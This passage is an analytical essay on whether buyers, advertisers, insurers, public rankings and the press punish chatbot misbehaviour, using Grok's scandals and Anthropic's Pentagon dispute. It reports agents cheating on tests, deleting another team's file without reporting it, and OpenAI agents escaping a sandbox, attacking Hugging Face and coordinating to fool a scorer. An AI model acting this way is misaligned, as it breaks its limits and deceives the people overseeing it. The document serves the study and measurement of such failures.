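Buyers at companies and public agencies decide what their organizations pay for, and they have more reason than consumers to punish unreliability, because they may put the chatbot in front of their own customers or let it work on their files. A consumer who finds Grok's outbursts funny can install it in a minute and lose nothing, but a manager who chooses it for 10,000 employees has to compare it with other products first and defend the choice if it goes wrong. xAI's small share of business customers is consistent with this, although Grok had other weaknesses that could also explain it.

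Businesses mostly care about the product they are buying, though. Microsoft's corporate customers were unconcerned about Sydney because they were paying for databases and office software. A company can therefore keep a notorious consumer chatbot and sell a tamer version to businesses, as long as those businesses believe the two are different.

The US government's dealings with xAI are the main counterexample to the idea that large buyers punish misbehavior:

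| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, 2025 | Grok praises Hitler on X |
| July 14, 2025 | The Pentagon announces a contract worth up to $200 million for xAI |
| September 25, 2025 | The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, offers them Grok |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon reportedly agrees to use Grok in classified systems |
| August 31, 2026 | The Pentagon adds Grok to a platform for more than 3 million personnel |

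The first contract shows that the posts didn't stop the Pentagon, but not that they helped xAI. According to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI received contracts of the same size on the same day. Officials are very unlikely to have chosen all four companies within six days of the posts. The $200 million was a ceiling, and outsiders couldn't tell how much xAI had earned. According to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*, there were still no public contracting records for any of the four deals two months later.

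The GSA acted more like a cautious buyer. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* cites a Wired report that an earlier deal fell through because of the antisemitic posts. The agency's safety team then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the behavior and looked for its cause. It concluded that agencies could use Grok 4 within its guidelines. If Wired is right, the scandal delayed xAI's deal by some weeks.

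That deal involved little money. GSA (2025) set the price at $0.42 per organization for 18 months, so a hundred agencies would have paid xAI $42 in total. The deal also gave xAI access to officials who might later buy a full subscription, and evidence that a government had tested and accepted Grok.

Federal staff still had doubts about Grok. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that Grok was still missing from USAi, the GSA's own site for trying out AI models, largely because of safety concerns. The GSA was nonetheless offering Grok to other agencies. Public Citizen, a group that wants Grok out of government, says in *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* that GSA officials had warned that Grok was too compliant and easy to manipulate. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) says the National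 Security Agency had reportedly found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with other models. The letter also cites a report that the Pentagon's head of responsible AI had left partly because safety had become an afterthought.

The Pentagon still added Grok to its enterprise AI portal. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Grok had met "Impact Level 5", the security standard for sensitive but unclassified data. That standard covers how safely a system stores and processes information, so a chatbot could meet it and still give offensive or dangerous answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that the rollout covered civilian staff as well as troops.

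Favoritism toward Musk, a former White House adviser, is an obvious but incomplete explanation. Trump had fallen out with him by the summer of 2025 and threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. The Pentagon also wanted several suppliers, to avoid depending on one, and models without restrictions on lawful use. A buyer with those priorities may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

The government's existing rules could have led to a different decision about Grok. An essay in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the administration's guidelines rule out systems whose developers haven't shown robust, publicly verifiable safety testing. If so, a stricter policy wouldn't have helped much, because the officials who wanted Grok could have set it aside too.

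### Advertisers and insurers

Advertisers can cut X's revenue even if no users leave, and few brands want their ads next to a picture of an undressed stranger. In November 2023, IBM, Apple, Disney and others suspended advertising on X after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. That is the best evidence that advertisers will act, but they were reacting to Musk's words and to the posts next to their ads, not to a chatbot.

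X has since made it riskier for advertisers to act together. In August 2024 it sued a group of advertisers and the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an industry body that set standards for where brands should appear, accusing them of an illegal boycott. The alliance shut down within days. A company can still leave quietly, but one advertiser's departure costs X little. SpaceX told investors that Grok's racier modes could cause an advertiser backlash, but there is no good public estimate of how much advertising X lost over the images. Advertisers also have little influence over a separate app funded by subscriptions.

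Insurers can shift the cost of a scandal back onto the companies that make or use the AI system. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and losses caused by generative AI from general liability policies. If a shop's policy includes such an exclusion and its chatbot defames a customer, the shop might have to pay the whole claim itself. That risk should make the owner choose a chatbot more carefully, provided they know about the exclusion.

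An exclusion can also weaken the pressure, because an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has no reason to find out how often the product fails and can't charge more for a bad one. But in 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover, developed by the startup Armilla, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did when they first assessed it. To price such a policy, they need a measured failure rate. This kind of cover suits a customer service bot better than Grok's image feature, which was working much as designed. The largest AI companies can also afford to pay most claims themselves, so insurance is likely to affect their customers first.

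### Counting failures instead of collecting screenshots

A viral screenshot shows that a chatbot failed once, but not how often it fails. Suppose one chatbot writes a billion replies a day and fails in one out of 10 million, and another writes a million replies a day and fails in one out of 100,000. The first fails 100 times a day and the second only 10, so the first will probably cause more scandals. A customer who judges by the headlines would then choose the second, even though it fails a hundred times as often per reply.

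Incident databases don't solve this problem. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, relies largely on press reports, so a famous product gets more entries partly because journalists watch it more closely. Readers can still use such records to check whether a company has had the same failure before.

Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps, since listed companies rarely disclose their AI incidents to investors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law's definition of these incidents is too narrow to cover Tay, Sydney or Grok's images. It includes deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe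 more likely.

The EU's AI Act is broader. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, which can include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Sexualized images of real women might well qualify. In both places the reports go to officials, and California will publish only anonymized summaries, so the reports may make a penalty more likely but won't help customers choose between chatbots.

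Public test rankings allow that comparison. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a site that shows how models behave on 17 sets of tests. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they don't end up in the models' training data. The company says it tests each new release and publishes every result.

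Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the cheating test, in which each model faces 25 scenarios, with five runs of every variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

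Someone who relied on the news might have expected a different ranking. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate. It is a newer model, and OpenAI may have fixed what went wrong. A reader who knew only about the July incident would have missed any improvement, as well as the much higher cheating rates at companies that had no such story.

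A ranking also changes what a company can gain from bad behavior. A scandal gives the company a burst of attention that rivals don't get, but a bad score in a ranking makes rivals look better, and the comparison is still there when the next model comes out. Rankings should affect conversion and payment more than awareness, particularly among businesses, which are more likely than consumers to look up a test before they buy.

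Small differences in the ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not be better than Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%. The order also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, potentially including those it ranks.

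Its cheating rates also don't measure the behavior that made Grok notorious. A model could do every office task honestly and still edit photos to undress people on request. And a high rate of sexual or offensive output would attract some customers, who could use a ranking of permissiveness to choose a model.

### What journalists could report instead

Journalists control much of the awareness a scandal creates, and they could report the failure rate, the people harmed and the remedy instead of the strangest quotation. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute published research on how often AI models broke the rules unprompted in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's headline, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, emphasized the spectacle rather than the rates. Those ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026),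 in *最新安全评估报告*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

The headline was true, but a much better set of models would have earned it too. If a model cheats with probability $f$ in each of $n$ independent runs, the chance that it cheats at least once is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

GPT-5.4 had 475 runs. Over that many runs, a model that cheated only 1% of the time would still have a 99% chance of being caught at least once. "Every model cheated" therefore tells readers little about how often to expect it, while the rates also show that one model did it almost twice as often as another. (The institute treats its figures as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.)

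Research on other subjects suggests that how the press covers something matters more than whether it covers it at all. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) combined earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% after coverage of a celebrity's suicide. When the coverage named the method, suicides by that method rose by about 30%. They found no clear effect from general reporting on suicide. Lankford and Madfis (2018) similarly argue in *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else* that the press should deny mass killers fame but still cover their crimes thoroughly.

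The comparison with AI is loose, because an app doesn't seek fame and most people who read about Grok weren't at risk of copying anyone. But an article that quotes a working prompt teaches readers how to make the image. It could instead report how often Grok complied, what happened to the women in the pictures and how a victim can get one removed. Conger and colleagues' count of the images was closer to this kind of reporting, and it made the scandal look more serious than any single picture could have.

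*The Oxygen of Amplification* (Phillips, 2018) addresses the harder question of whether to cover something at all. Phillips interviewed journalists about their reporting on online extremists and trolls, and recommends asking whether a story has already spread beyond the community where it began. If it hasn't, coverage may spread it further than the trolls could. By that standard, a reporter might ignore a handful of users who got a chatbot to say something vile. Grok's images, which had real victims, had clearly passed the threshold by early January.

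Reporting less has a serious drawback, because the other pressures often depend on the press. Apple contacted X and Grok after it received complaints and "saw news coverage of the scandal", according to NBC's account in 9to5Mac. The August 2025 warning about Grok's image generator got much less publicity, and xAI expanded the feature anyway. If the press had kept quiet in January to avoid advertising Grok, xAI might have avoided the investigations as well.

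News outlets also have a commercial reason to prefer stories about dramatic AI misbehavior. The Upworthy trials suggest that negative headlines bring few extra clicks, but anger makes people share articles, and a table of failure rates won't anger many people.

### Did restraint pay for Claude?

Restraint can also get a company into the news. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on contract terms that would keep the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and ordered its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge ruled the government's actions "illegal and baseless", Vincent reports.

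Over the same months, Claude's share of daily US chatbot-app users grew almost ninefold, according to Blacker's Apptopia data:

| App | January 2026 | April 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.5% | 13.1% | +11.6 |
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 38.1% | −7.2 |
| Gemini | about 25% | about 25% | about 0 |
| All others, including Grok | about 28% | about 24% | about −4 |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.) Claude gained far more than the 3.2 points Grok had gained during its image scandal, although Grok did so in a single month.

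ChatGPT very probably lost users as well as market share. The whole market would have had to grow by 19% between January and April for ChatGPT to keep the same number of daily US app users. Blacker reports growth of only 3.8% from February to April. If the market was about the same size in April as in January, ChatGPT lost roughly 16% of its daily US app users.

Some of that loss followed the dispute closely. At the end of February, just as the government was cutting off Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app jumped 295% in one day, and that Claude's downloads rose by about half. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so the number who left may be smaller than the percentage suggests. People who delete the app can also keep their accounts, or reinstall the app a week later.

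Given the timing, the dispute probably won Claude some users, but there are strong rival explanations for the rest of its growth. Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6, on February 5. Three days later it ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbot answers, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT the next day. Claude was also becoming popular for coding and office work. Blacker doesn't give a cause for Claude's growth, and monthly shares can't separate the effects of events within four weeks of each other.

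How long the growth lasted is more informative. Goya's politically motivated buyers were gone within three weeks, but Claude was still gaining in April. According to Blacker, about half of occasional AI app users stop in any given month, while almost none of the heaviest users do. If Claude's newcomers had been occasional users who installed it only to make a point, about three quarters of them would have left after two months. The dispute may have persuaded them to try Claude, but many must have found it useful, or else other people kept arriving for other reasons.

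Even the users who came because of the dispute may not have been rewarding restraint. Some probably wanted to annoy the Trump administration, and others had never heard of Claude before the government attacked its maker. With 1.5% of the market, Claude was like the obscure novelists who gained from bad reviews, and almost any front-page story might have helped it. A market leader that took the same stand would have reached fewer people who didn't already know its product. Anthropic's restraint also concerned what the military could do with its model, so the episode is only indirect evidence that customers will pay for a chatbot that behaves better toward them or toward strangers.

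Because of its stand, Anthropic also lost its place on the Pentagon's platform, where Claude was supposed to join Gemini, and spent about six months under a label that could scare off other customers. ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform without Claude.
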